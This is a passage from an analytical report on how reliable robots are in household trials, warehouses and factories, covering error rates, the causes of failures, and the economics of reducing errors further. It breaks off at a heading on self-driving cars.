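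In simulation, Li and colleagues found that most of the gain from practice carried over to scenes the robot had not practised in. Practising in tidy scenes raised success on the RoboTwin tasks by 12.8 percentage points in those scenes, and by 11.6 points in scenes with added clutter and different lighting, backgrounds and table heights. The robot still failed 62% of the time in the unfamiliar scenes, so the result concerns the early part of the learning curve, before success reaches 90%.

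### Closed and open sets of situations

In a closed set of situations, a robot meets the same few difficulties often enough to learn from each one, and no new ones appear. The experiments with memory cards and boxes come close to these conditions. They show that practice can remove most of the errors that remain after imitation learning, and they give no clear sign that going from 90% to 99% reliability takes ten times as much effort as reaching 90%. Epoch AI notes that a factory can keep its surroundings stable and arrange them around the robot. A home keeps changing, and its owner would not want to retrain the robot after buying new pans.

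When a robot faces an open-ended set of situations, the few unfamiliar ones can cause most of its errors. Suppose 5% of a household robot's attempts involve unfamiliar situations, and it fails in 10% of those attempts and 0.3% of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 0.8%. If practice removed every error in familiar situations, the rate would still be 0.5%. To reach 0.1%, the robot would also have to fail less often in unfamiliar situations, or practise in enough of them that those still unfamiliar made up no more than 1% of its attempts.

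A robot could also practise each unfamiliar situation after encountering it. In the rare-case model with s = 2, going from 99% to 99.9% success requires learning about 860 new situations. If each took as long as most of the Berkeley tasks, the practice would take between 860 and 2,150 hours, or roughly six months to just over a year of full-time work, with a person present for much of it. Robots already at work might share the practice, and practice on one object might prepare a policy for others, which would reduce the total. But the practice experiments mostly trained a separate policy for each task, so they provide little evidence on how much learning one rare situation helps a robot with the next.

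## Household trials in simulation, laboratories and unfamiliar homes

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports that robots in simulation had success rates of 89.4% on the RLBench benchmark and 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K. The two benchmarks measure different things, so the gap alone doesn't show that robots have mastered single movements but not chores.

RLBench has short tasks for one arm fixed to a table, such as opening a drawer or stacking blocks. BEHAVIOR-1K has a thousand household activities, chosen after a survey of what people would like robots to do. For these activities, a simulated robot has to move around a furnished house, find the right objects and reach a required end state, such as clean dishes in a cupboard.

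The length of household activities could alone explain most of this gap. If an activity were a chain of 19 independent steps, each with the 89.4% success rate of an RLBench task, a robot would complete the whole chain about 12% of the time. The two figures are therefore compatible with the same error rate per step, but they don't prove it, because the household robot also has to search and navigate, and the two results come from different policies.

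Neither success rate distinguishes harmless failures from dangerous ones. ResponsibleRobotBench, whose tasks include physical hazards, also scores safety and reports a safe-completion rate of 64%. The other 36% of runs did not necessarily cause harm, because a robot that stops before finishing also fails to complete its task safely. A household would want separate rates for harmful and harmless failures.

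### Chores chosen by an outsider

Benjie Holson, the roboticist Brooks quotes on folding laundry, listed everyday tasks that he considered hard for robots and called them the Humanoid Olympics. Physical Intelligence attempted them with robot arms instead of humanoids. The tasks included unlocking a door with a key, making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt inside out and driving through a door. According to Epoch AI, the company collected less than nine hours of task-specific data for most tasks, and the average success rate was about 52%.

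Nine hours is not much, only about 270 demonstrations if each takes two minutes. But a robot that fails 48% of the time has not reached even 90% reliability. Holson also chose the tasks for their difficulty, so their average doesn't represent housework as a whole.

These failures also don't appear to come mainly from unfamiliar objects. In the videos, the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those particular locks. Epoch AI found no demonstration of it opening any other lock. Holson called the task "a crazy hard precision skill", especially for a robot that cannot sense force, and a robot can fail at such a task for the same reason every time.

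Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, have since repeated three of the tasks (the sandwich, the shirt and the door) with a newer, general model from Physical Intelligence. Without task-specific tuning, the model performed nearly as well as all of the policies that the company had tuned separately for each task. But the paper measured task progress, the average share of a task that the robot completed, so it doesn't give a new success rate to compare with the 52%.

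The same model matched the practised policies of Amin and colleagues at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. It had learned partly from recordings of those policies at work, including failures. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, its quality and any mistakes. When they run the model, they always prompt it for high quality and no mistakes. The model did worse on all these tasks when they left out either the labels or the recordings of robots working by themselves.

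This partly answers a doubt about the practice experiments, which mostly trained one policy per task. Engineers can combine what several specialists have learned in a single model, but they still have to train a specialist on each difficult task first. A combined model that only matches the specialists also makes errors as often as they do.

### Homes outside the training data

Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 was trained on data from about 104 homes. In homes it had not seen, it could put objects away, move clothes to a laundry basket and make beds. Epoch AI reports that it performed nearly as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes, although π0.5 often failed on the first try.

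If training in the test home itself helps only a little, most of the remaining failures must come from difficulties the robot also has in homes it knows, rather than from the unfamiliar layout and furniture.

Physical Intelligence also retrained π0.5 without some of its data. The full version used about 400 hours of data from the kind of mobile robot in the tests, data from stationary robots in many other homes, data from other types of robot, and captioned or labelled images from the web. The company measured how often the robot succeeded and how often it followed its instructions, in conditions similar to the training data and in conditions outside it.

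| Training data | Success, familiar conditions | Instructions followed, familiar conditions | Instructions followed, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 86% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 86% | 80% |
| Without other types of robot | 67% | 74% | 67% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 66% | 33% |

The last two columns come from different tests, so scores are comparable only within each column, and the higher score under unfamiliar conditions doesn't mean those conditions were easier. Web data made almost no difference under familiar conditions. Under unfamiliar ones, it cut the share of instructions the robot failed to follow from 20% to 6%, and data from stationary robots in other homes cut it from 67% to 6%.

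This is good evidence against the fourth premise of the argument, that training on one rare situation does little for the others. Pictures of objects the robot had never handled helped it follow instructions in new situations. But this transfer may be weaker for grasping errors, because a captioned photograph of a colander provides little information about how heavy it is or where to grip it.

Yang and colleagues measured a far lower success rate for π0.5 than the company's own 83%, but they tested it in simulation and on different tasks.

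Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in 14 scenarios set in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. The robot received three to six instructions in a row in each scenario, such as to tidy items, use furniture or clean up a spill. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6.

Success here is measured per instruction. If its errors were independent, a robot that followed 90% of instructions would complete 73% of three-instruction sequences and 53% of six-instruction sequences. Someone who wants a tidy kitchen would care about the completion rate for whole sequences.

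Two other experiments tested the model on new tasks. It could wipe a pair of headphones, press down the plunger of a French press and scoop rice into a cooker, although the team had collected no robot data for these tasks. It did much worse on such tasks when the researchers removed the most varied 20% of its robot data than when they removed a random 20%. Variety in the data also mattered in Lin and colleagues' experiment with new places.

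The robot could not do longer new tasks without help. According to Ai and colleagues, asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work, but it managed much of the task when a person talked it through the steps: open the fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the fryer. It could already make the movements but lacked the plan. The team then trained a second policy to give the step-by-step instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person.

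Teaching a robot a plan by talking to it takes much less work than recording demonstrations with a remote-controlled arm. If this method works for most new appliances, it would reduce the work needed to handle each rare situation, though someone would still have to notice the situation and provide the lesson.

The same work directly compared the model with human operators at folding shirts. The test used a larger pair of arms for which the team had no laundry data. The model succeeded 80% of the time. The ten operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice at controlling robots but had never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Even with expert human judgement, about one attempt in five failed. Some of the difficulty probably comes from the arms and grippers, and the operators might have overcome part of it with practice.

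### Figure's test in 30 homes

The largest and most recent of these trials took place in September 2026, when the company Figure tested its humanoid robot with a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented the homes and that the robot worked there "without any new training". He also posted four hours of video.

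The robot had trained on the three chores, but in other places. The Chinese outlet 腾讯科技, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* (2026), notes that Figure's term "zero-shot" refers to the homes and objects, not the tasks. None of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the task data, and the robot used the sofas, beds and tables already in each home.

Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, as Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes:

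| Chore | What the robot had to achieve | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | Put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Fold towels | Fold each towel so that its four corners nearly meet, within an inch | 3 minutes per towel |
| Make a bed | Bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed, with the cover smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

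Runs received no partial credit, and a run counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety reasons. For each chore, Figure used one fixed version of the policy in all 30 homes, chosen without using the test results. These rules are stricter than those of most robot demonstrations, and they measure what a household would want to know, which is whether the robot can finish a chore without someone having to step in.

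The robot completed 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). If the trials were independent, the true rate would lie between about 52% and 61%. But the range for homes in general is wider because the trials came from only 30 homes. All the homes were rentals in one region.

Figure trained a second policy on the same task data but without pretraining on human behaviour. It succeeded in 9% of trials in most accounts, although Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives 8.3%. Pretraining multiplied the success rate by about six but only halved the error rate, from 91% to 44%. Measured in nines of reliability, the robot improved from almost zero to about a third of a nine.

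An all-or-nothing score exaggerates improvement in the middle of the range. Suppose that the living-room runs succeeded at the overall average rates and that each of 14 toys was an independent step. Raising the success rate for the whole room from 9% to 56% would then require raising the success rate per toy from 84% to 96%. To tidy the whole room 99% of the time, the robot would have to cut its failure rate per toy from 4% to 0.07%, a reduction by a factor of more than 50, even though it can already retry each toy.

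智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a Figure video in which the robot missed the last object, then retried from a different angle and picked it up. In another video, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels. That was well within the time limit, but such limits can cause slow successes to be counted as failures, even when a family out for the day might not mind the delay.

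Pretraining also made unfamiliar homes less of an obstacle. Helix 02, the company's previous model, needed data from the place where it would work. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 used half as much task data and matched, in 30 unfamiliar homes, the success rate Helix 02 had reached at a single familiar site. This is an impressive gain in flexibility, but the failure rate stayed about the same.

These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not yet been independently peer reviewed. The company cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

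### The recordings behind Helix 2.5

The pretraining data, which Figure calls Index, consists of videos of people doing everyday work at home and in businesses. Contributors record it with a phone app or wearable cameras. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports over 16 million uploaded videos from 108 countries and about 30 minutes of new video every second, or roughly 43,000 hours a day. By the time of the Helix 2.5 test, the rate had risen to about 35 minutes a second.

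Per 1,000 hours of data, the company counts 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. At 30 minutes of data per second, 1,000 hours arrive in about 33 minutes. The number of environments is similar to the number of homes used to train π0.5, although a person filming a kitchen provides different information from a robot working in one.

These counts can't simply be multiplied by the size of the collection, because as it grows, more of the new video shows objects already in it. In the rare-case model with s = 2, a hundred times as many hours would contain only ten times as many kinds of object.

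Figure tries to counter this with software that discards clips too similar to earlier ones and uses quotas to balance the mix of tasks. Both measures increase the share of rare situations in training, much as in the calculation where a robot studies each situation once instead of waiting for it to recur. The company expects each new contributor to add objects and habits that nobody could have listed beforehand. This could supply examples of rare situations before any robot fails in them, which a cycle of failures and fixes does not do.

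The rise from 9% to 56% shows that human video helps a great deal with some chores. But handling toys, towels and bedding requires little sense of touch, so the result doesn't settle Brooks's objection that such data omits touch.

### Six household tasks and their grades

In March 2026 Epoch AI graded six household tasks by the best performance any robot had shown. "Early research stage" means robots have shown only fragments of a task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means they have shown most of the required skills with reasonable reliability in controlled surroundings. No task reached the two higher grades, which require use outside the laboratory.

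| Task | Grade | Main gaps in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | No robot had cooked pasta or made a salad, or learned a new recipe from a few examples |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Robots spilled water and poured it on leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot could load the dishwasher, put things away and wipe surfaces |
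| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had taken a bag out of an indoor bin and closed it |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Success fell on harder garments |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Robots often failed on the first try |

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. The tests of π0.7 include replacing the bag in a trash can, peeling vegetables and slicing a whole zucchini. These tasks cover one of the missing steps in taking out the trash and some of the preparation that people had done for earlier cooking robots. Peeling and slicing vegetables is still only a small part of making a meal, and replacing a bag doesn't include carrying the full one to an outdoor bin.

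Helix 2.5 provides much stronger evidence on beds and towels than was available in March. Figure's earlier video of a robot tidying a sofa area did not show whether it could do the same elsewhere, whereas the new trials cover 30 homes. They confirm that the skills transfer, but the measured reliability is lower than the grade might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that a general robot priced at around $20,000 would find a large consumer market if it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. To complete more than 90% of trials like Figure's, the robot would have to fail less than a quarter as often as it did.

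### What goes wrong

The trials provide many examples of failure but few counts. The examples fall into five overlapping groups.

| Cause | Examples | Evidence on frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The arm never gets near the object | 84 of 90 runs on one simulated task with few demonstrations (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Grasping and precision | A missed toy, a key that has to fit its lock | Frequent failures on the first try, but no counts |
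| Deformable objects | Jeans, bunched towels | Failures on 25% of harder garments, compared with 5% on T-shirts and shorts |
| Unexpected object states | A fallen carton, a nearly full dishwasher, dried food | Simulated recoveries only, since nobody has tested most such states |
| Planning and instructions | An unfamiliar air fryer, a familiar task in reverse | Large differences between models, but few whole-task rates |

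The laundry figures come from Epoch AI's review of Physical Intelligence's results. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that cloth is difficult because a towel keeps changing shape, has no single correct place to grasp, and can bunch up or fall if one finger slips slightly. Such a slip could therefore count as a grasping failure or as a problem with deformable objects. The causes also combine in a living room. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* lists scattered objects, narrow paths between furniture, and soft items that move when the robot touches them.

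A robot that seems to misunderstand an instruction may have failed at planning instead. Ai and colleagues asked robots to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though their training data showed only the reverse. Earlier models tended to repeat the task from training. The new model did much better, but only when a second network supplied pictures of how each next stage should look. A robot with this weakness would make the same mistake whenever a household's habits differ from the training data, so one fault could produce many errors that seem unrelated.

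A long tail is most likely in the fourth group, unexpected object states. A plate may be clean, greasy, cracked or stuck to another plate, and a dishwasher can be full in many different ways. Epoch AI points out that a new kitchen may be easier for robots than such changes in familiar objects, and that the demonstrations in new homes did not test these changes. Tests that include few of these states understate how much rare causes of failure matter in daily use.

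At today's error rates, a few common causes probably account for most failures. Robots often fail even in places and with objects they have trained on, as the comparisons for π0.5 and Helix 02 show. Where researchers have counted failures by stage, as with Li and colleagues' simulated arm and the pancake robot, most occur at a single stage.

However, the stage at which a robot fails doesn't show why it failed. A robot can misplace an object because the object is slippery, something is in the way or the camera's view is blocked, and each of these can happen in many ways. Even in a familiar home, toys lie in a different arrangement each time. The success of Index also fits both explanations, because such a broad collection could have fixed one common weakness or thousands of rare ones.

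Figure could test this with its own recordings. The 420 trials include 183 failures. If sorting them by cause turned up 5 causes that occurred only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure has a new cause would be 5/183, or about 3%. With 90 such causes, it would be about 49%, and rare causes would already dominate the failures. The most useful categories would each group failures that a single fix can remove.

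If common causes do account for most failures, household robots could improve quickly for a while without any progress on the rare ones. Suppose that 40 of the 44 percentage points of failure come from a few common causes and 4 from many rare ones. Fixing all the common causes would raise success to 96%, and every remaining failure would have a rare cause.

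## Error rates of robots at work

Robots at work repeat one job thousands of times a day, so their records can include errors too rare to show up in a trial of 420 chores. Amazon has published the most detailed records. Its robots fail far more often than once in a thousand attempts, but they are still useful because most failures in the warehouse do little harm.

### Picking parcels from a pile

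Amazon's Robin robot arms use suction cups to pick parcels one at a time from a pile on a conveyor belt and place them on small mobile robots. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet picked over 200 million parcels with a success rate of 98%. On its busiest days the fleet handled up to 5 million parcels, so a 2% failure rate would mean about 100,000 failed picks a day.

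To reduce failures, the team trained a model on about 395,000 past picks to predict whether a planned pick would succeed, and had the robot try the most promising pick first. About 15% of the training examples were failures, deliberately more than in a random sample. In tests with over a million picks per method, the failure rate fell from 7.7% with hand-written rules to 6.3% with the model. In a smaller test that allowed picks far from a parcel's centre, it fell from 5.0% to 3.8%. All these rates are well above the fleet's 2%, so Robin's error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions.

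Two years later, much of the same team trained the software to adjust each pick before making it. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) compared the old and new versions over a million picks each, in test cells that resemble Robin's. The rate of missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, but two other kinds of failure did not improve. The software found no feasible pick in about 4.5% of cases, and the arm lifted several parcels at once in just under 1%. If the three kinds of failure don't overlap, the total fell only from 7.6% to 7.2%.

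Each of these changes removed about a fifth of the failures it targeted. At that rate, reducing failures tenfold would take about ten such changes. The papers don't show whether each change takes more work than the one before. The 2025 improvement took only 1,000 new picks by physical robots, although it relied on a success predictor that Amazon had already trained on production data.

Most missed picks do little harm. If the parcel stays on the belt or falls back onto it, the robot tries again. But if the parcel lands outside the belt, a person has to fetch it, and it may be damaged or block the machine.

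### Stowing items on crowded shelves

Another Amazon robot, Vulcan, works with single products instead of parcels. In the version that Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe, it puts products into fabric bins that already hold other things. Elastic bands cover the front of each bin, and one warehouse may stock more than a million different items. The robot pulls the bands aside, makes room with a thin metal plank and pushes the item in. Human observers checked the outcome of 100,000 attempts:

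| Outcome | Share of attempts | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.86% | None |
| Item not stowed, but still in the gripper | 9.31% | Lost time |
| Item on the floor | 3.77% | A person picks it up |
| Other problem, such as an item sticking out of the bin | 0.82% | Possible trouble later |
| Damaged item | 0.24% | A lost sale or replacement |

The same robot has an error rate of 14%, 4.8% or 0.24%, depending on which rows count as errors. Its reliability ranges from less than one nine to more than two and a half nines.

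The causes of these failures are some of the best evidence on the long tail. The leading cause of dropped items is elastic bands that the robot had not pulled fully aside, but it accounts for only 19% of them. Eliminating it would lower the drop rate from 3.8% to about 3.1%. Falls cause just over a quarter of the damage, inserting books 14%, crushing light boxes 10%, the plank 6%, and other causes the remaining 45% or so. In laboratory tests where researchers counted failures by stage, one stage usually accounted for most of them. Here the failures are spread much more widely, as the long-tail premise predicts for a robot that handles a million kinds of object.

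Some of these causes look easy to fix. For example, Hudson and colleagues suggest gripping light boxes more gently. Others depend on details of the item, as when a book's pages catch on the neighbouring item and fold backwards. The researchers think that force sensing alone will not remove the long tail of dropped items, because soft objects don't transmit force consistently. They want to use cameras to monitor the item as it goes in.

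In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. If the error rates above applied during that month, each robot caused about 13 defects an hour and damaged an item roughly every hour and a half. Inbound Logistics' *Enter* reports that the system was three times as fast in May 2025 as 18 months earlier. No comparable series exists for its error rate, so its progress in reliability is harder to judge.

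Vulcan also takes items out of bins. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reports that 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) succeeded between January and March 2025. The system passed about 19.4% of requests to people because it could not find a workable plan. If the 5,157 attempts were the remaining requests, the robot completed about 73% of all requests. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports a similar figure from Amazon, which claims that Vulcan can handle around 75% of the items in its warehouses, but that is a share of items, not requests.

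Amazon's own counts don't support 99% reliability per attempt for Vulcan or Robin, yet Epoch AI names Vulcan as an example of picking and placing varied items with over 99% reliability. Its figure comes from interviews with roboticists, who put such warehouse systems above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. The interviewees may have counted only failures that cause damage, since 99.76% of Vulcan's stowing attempts did none. They may also have had easier jobs in mind, such as unloading cardboard boxes.

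### Results from factories

The most reliable result with published counts comes from a station that solders cables to electric motors. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on the production line of their company, Neuromeka. Over 5 hours and 10 minutes, the robot soldered three flexible cables to each of 108 motors, with a clearance of 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres around each cable. It succeeded in 322 of 324 operations, or 99.4%. If the operations were independent, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.9%. If the two failures occurred on different motors, 98.1% of the motors had all three cables soldered successfully.

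Less than 20 minutes of recorded data per task was enough, because learned policies control only the movements that vary, such as guiding a cable into its hole, and the rest are programmed. When a force sensor under the motor detects a stuck cable, the arm pulls back a few millimetres and tries again. In both failures, the software registered the cable as fully inserted before it was, so the robot never retried. Unnoticed failures also set the limit in the retry calculation.

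*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a Siemens project that went much less well. A team tuned the robot foundation model π0.5 to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and push it into a gap in a cardboard package. They recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours in all, but wrote that the final success rates "did not meet expectations". The paper gives no overall success rate for the last two trials, each with a pile of 30 bags. But its percentages for the different errors are possible only if the number of failures in each trial was a multiple of 13. Each trial therefore had at least 13 failures, an error rate of at least 43%.

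In 65% of these failures, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product instead of going into the gap. In 23%, the robot took several bags at once. The team traced many failures to cameras with a poor view of the objects, a problem that more demonstrations from the same cameras might not fix. The team had also planned for the robot to shake each bag to settle its contents, but gave this up because the policy has no memory and could not learn the repeated movement. A robot can therefore be unreliable even when it works at a fixed station with one product.

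For other workplaces, only the companies' own claims are available. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots insert connectors with flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability, at human speed. Figure claims 95% accuracy for a humanoid that sorted parcels on a conveyor belt for an hour, at about a quarter of the speed of an average worker. Outsiders can at least see in Figure's uncut video how the robot recovers when it struggles.

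Epoch AI graded five industrial tasks on the scale it used for housework. The scale's two highest grades are "pilot deployment", meaning limited real-world use, and "production deployment", meaning proven commercial use.

| Task | Grade in March 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varying fragility and weight | Production deployment | Robots do this in working warehouses |
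| Sort and handle parcels on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | One good hour-long demonstration, but no known use at work |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Robots have used only ports that are easy to reach |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Slow, and no evidence with new objects |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | One type of plank, and a person does the screwing |

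The highest grade goes to a simple movement in a setting the operator controls, though the objects vary enormously. The lower grades mostly reflect missing skills rather than the last few errors in a skill that already works.

Companies often report how much work their robots have done without saying how often the robots failed. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites several such reports. Figure reported that its robots worked ten-hour shifts at BMW and contributed to more than 30,000 cars, and Agility Robotics reported that its humanoid, Digit, moved over 100,000 containers at the logistics company GXO. Robots could reach such totals whether people intervened often or rarely.

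The public record also favours systems that companies keep using. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, an Amazon system that coordinates several robot arms. Amazon stopped using it within about four months, according to a note added in February 2026. The note gives no reason, so the problem may have been cost or speed rather than reliability.

### How operators keep rare situations away

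Amazon's stowing robot handles only some of the items that arrive at the warehouse. A worker inspects each item, holds back damaged goods and unsuitable products such as liquids, and places the rest on a conveyor. One worker can feed three robots. Amazon designed the system to stow 80% of items, leaving the rest to people.

The software then chooses among up to 32 waiting items and up to 52 bins, favoring easier attempts that put an item into a space that is already free. These make up about 80% of attempts and succeed 91% of the time. When the robot has to push other items aside, success falls to 67%. A household robot has less choice, because people want particular items put in particular places.

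Engineers also remove variation from the workplace. Siemens installed extra lights and held the boxes and bins in fixed positions. Neuromeka's workers place the cables in a holder and return every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and take away finished motors. At Amazon, one machine turns each item the right way round and another opens the elastic bands, leaving the main arm to make space and insert the item.

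Together, these measures limit the robot to a short list of situations, which in the rare-case model makes further nines of reliability much easier to achieve. A person handles the excluded situations, and the robot's error rate doesn't include them.

Asking for help takes up the helper's time and can also add to warehouse traffic. Huxiu explains that when Vulcan cannot take an item from a bin, the whole shelf may have to make another trip to a human worker. Amazon now has over a million robots, but most move things around, and only a few thousand are arms that handle products or parcels. The company expects to more than double the number of arms in 2026. Robots can therefore spread quickly through warehouses with error rates that would be unacceptable in a home with nobody there to help.

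### New items in a pharmacy and in a home

Operators can prepare a robot for new objects if they know which ones are coming. A robot made by the Chinese company Galbot takes boxes of medicine off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse and drops them into a chute for delivery workers. Understanding AI (2026) reports that staff had to train the robot on every new product, which the company says takes five minutes. This adds little work for the warehouse because it decides what it stocks.

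A home has no such list. In the earlier example of a flat where 1% of 1,000 daily pick-ups involved a new kind of object, five minutes of training for each would take 50 minutes a day. The robot would also have to recognise each object as new before it made a mistake. New objects might become less frequent in some homes after a few weeks, but visitors, shopping and presents would keep bringing them in.

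The first home services try to manage this in other ways. Tau Robotics sends a humanoid robot to clean customers' homes and charges by the hour. Hindustan Times describes these visits as a way to gather training data. A rival, Asimov, sends human cleaners covered in sensors. It offers the first three hours free and charges for later visits, apparently because a second recording of the same home is less valuable than the first. This pricing fits Lin and colleagues' finding that demonstrations in new places improve a policy more than further demonstrations in the same places.

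Another company, 1X, plans to put legged humanoids into homes by the end of 2026. It cannot control the furniture or objects in those homes, but it can choose its customers and limit the harm from failures. According to Understanding AI, 1X excludes families with young children from its test programme and has made the robot light and flexible so that a fall is less likely to injure anyone. Agility keeps its working humanoids in enclosures away from people, which would not work in a home.

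Understanding AI expects the first home services to be limited and some to depend heavily on teleoperation. A remote operator can guide the robot past an unfamiliar object, and the recording can serve as a demonstration. But the household has to let a stranger look through the robot's cameras, and the operator can't undo damage such as a broken glass. Unlike Figure's trials, a paid service could count a run with an intervention as a success if the customer got a clean room. Its success rate may therefore be a poor measure of the robot's autonomy.

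### What another nine is worth

The value of a lower error rate depends on the consequences of each failure. Suppose a robot does 20 tasks an hour and fails at 5% of them, and a person needs three minutes to fix each failure. The robot needs help once an hour on average, so one helper can serve at most 20 robots. In practice the limit is lower, because failures happen at random. With 20 robots, and fixes that take three minutes on average but vary in length, about three robots would be stopped at any moment.

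At a wage of $20 an hour, human help costs $1 per robot-hour. Each additional nine of reliability cuts the remaining cost by 90%, so it saves a tenth as much as the previous one.

| Error rate per task | Cost of help per robot-hour | Saving from the latest tenfold cut | Chance of 100 tasks without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.00 | – | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 10 cents | 90 cents | 61% |
| 0.05% | 1 cent | 9 cents | 95% |
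| 0.005% | 0.1 cents | 0.9 cents | 99.5% |

For a fleet of 10,000 robots that each work 5,000 hours a year, the first tenfold cut in the error rate saves $45 million a year, the second $4.5 million and the third $450,000. The savings per unit of work fall tenfold with each cut if every cut takes the same amount of work, and a hundredfold if each takes ten times as much work as the last.

A company may therefore stop improving a robot long before the remaining errors become technically hard to remove, so warehouse records are difficult to use as evidence that the last errors are the hardest. If Robin's failure rate stayed at 2% for years, the last errors might be hard to remove, or Amazon might have had better uses for its engineers.

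Damage makes failures more expensive. In Amazon's stowing data, about one defect in 20 was a damaged item. If one failure in 20 ruins something worth $20, damage adds another $1 per robot-hour at a 5% error rate. That doubles the savings in every row of the table, but they still shrink tenfold from one row to the next. They would shrink more slowly if the costly failures were also the last to be removed, as Koopman fears is the case for severe crashes.

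In a home, the value of each additional nine of reliability can rise before it falls. The calculation counts only the minutes a person spends helping, which makes sense when the helper also looks after other robots. But a robot that serves one family needs somebody within reach all the time. If that person's time is worth $20 an hour, cutting failures from one an hour to one every ten hours saves very little, because somebody still has to be there for the next failure. The household saves the full $20 an hour only when it can leave the robot by itself.

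The last column of the table shows roughly when that happens, assuming the robot does 100 tasks while the family is out. At an error rate of 5%, it almost never gets through the day without a failure. At 0.5%, 61% of days are free of failures, and at 0.05%, 95% are. Many families would probably find the robot much more useful with 95% of days free of failures than with 61%, even though the lower error rate saves only 9 cents an hour in help. After that, the value of each additional nine of reliability falls again, unless the remaining failures are dangerous.

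Remote help reduces this jump, because one operator can be on call for many homes. Hindustan Times reports that some companies already employ workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots. At $5 an hour, help for the robot in the example would cost 25 cents per robot-hour, and the next nine would save about 22 cents of that. Cheap operators could therefore bring robots into homes sooner and weaken the financial reason to make them fully autonomous.

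### Failures caused by wear

Some rare failures come from wear in the robot rather than from unfamiliar objects. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Understanding AI about several robots that began to fall over after working in the field for some time. One leg failed whenever the robot crouched but worked normally once it stood up. Over thousands of steps, a circuit board in the leg had gradually flexed until crouching disconnected a cable, and straightening the leg pushed the cable back in.

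No test on a new robot would have found this fault. The 3/n rule assumes that the chance of failure stays the same from one trial to the next, so 3,000 clean runs in the first week are weak evidence about the tenth month. Neuromeka's five hours and Figure's hour of parcel sorting are also too short to reveal this kind of fault.

Worn hardware can look like a policy error. Li and colleagues (2023) examined picks whose results their model had predicted wrongly and found that many involved hardware problems, such as a faulty suction cup. More training pictures of parcels would not have helped in those cases. The team plans to use the model to monitor the robots, presumably because an arm that keeps failing at easy picks probably has a worn part.

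Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times. A wire that bends ten times a minute for 16 hours a day would reach that number in under six years. But a robot has many wires, and one break may be enough to stop it. If each of 100 wires had a 1% chance of breaking within a year, the chance of at least one break would be 63%.

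Faults of this kind are in one respect easier to remove than errors caused by unfamiliar situations, because robots of the same model share the same parts. Once Agility had found the weak circuit board, a single redesign could protect all its later robots. But a fault may take months to appear, and engineers cannot make it appear sooner by collecting demonstrations.

Repairing robots faster is often cheaper than making them fail less often. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026), a talk on fleet software, ranks shortening repairs above preventing failures at Agility, which has staff on call. A robot that stops once every 100 hours and takes an hour to fix is available 99% of the time. Fixing it in six minutes raises that to 99.9%, as much as making the fault ten times rarer would. A warehouse with technicians and spare robots can recover this quickly.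 A household robot that breaks down every six weeks and waits two days for a technician is out of use nearly 5% of the time, even if its policy never makes a mistake.

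## What self-driving cars show about the last errors

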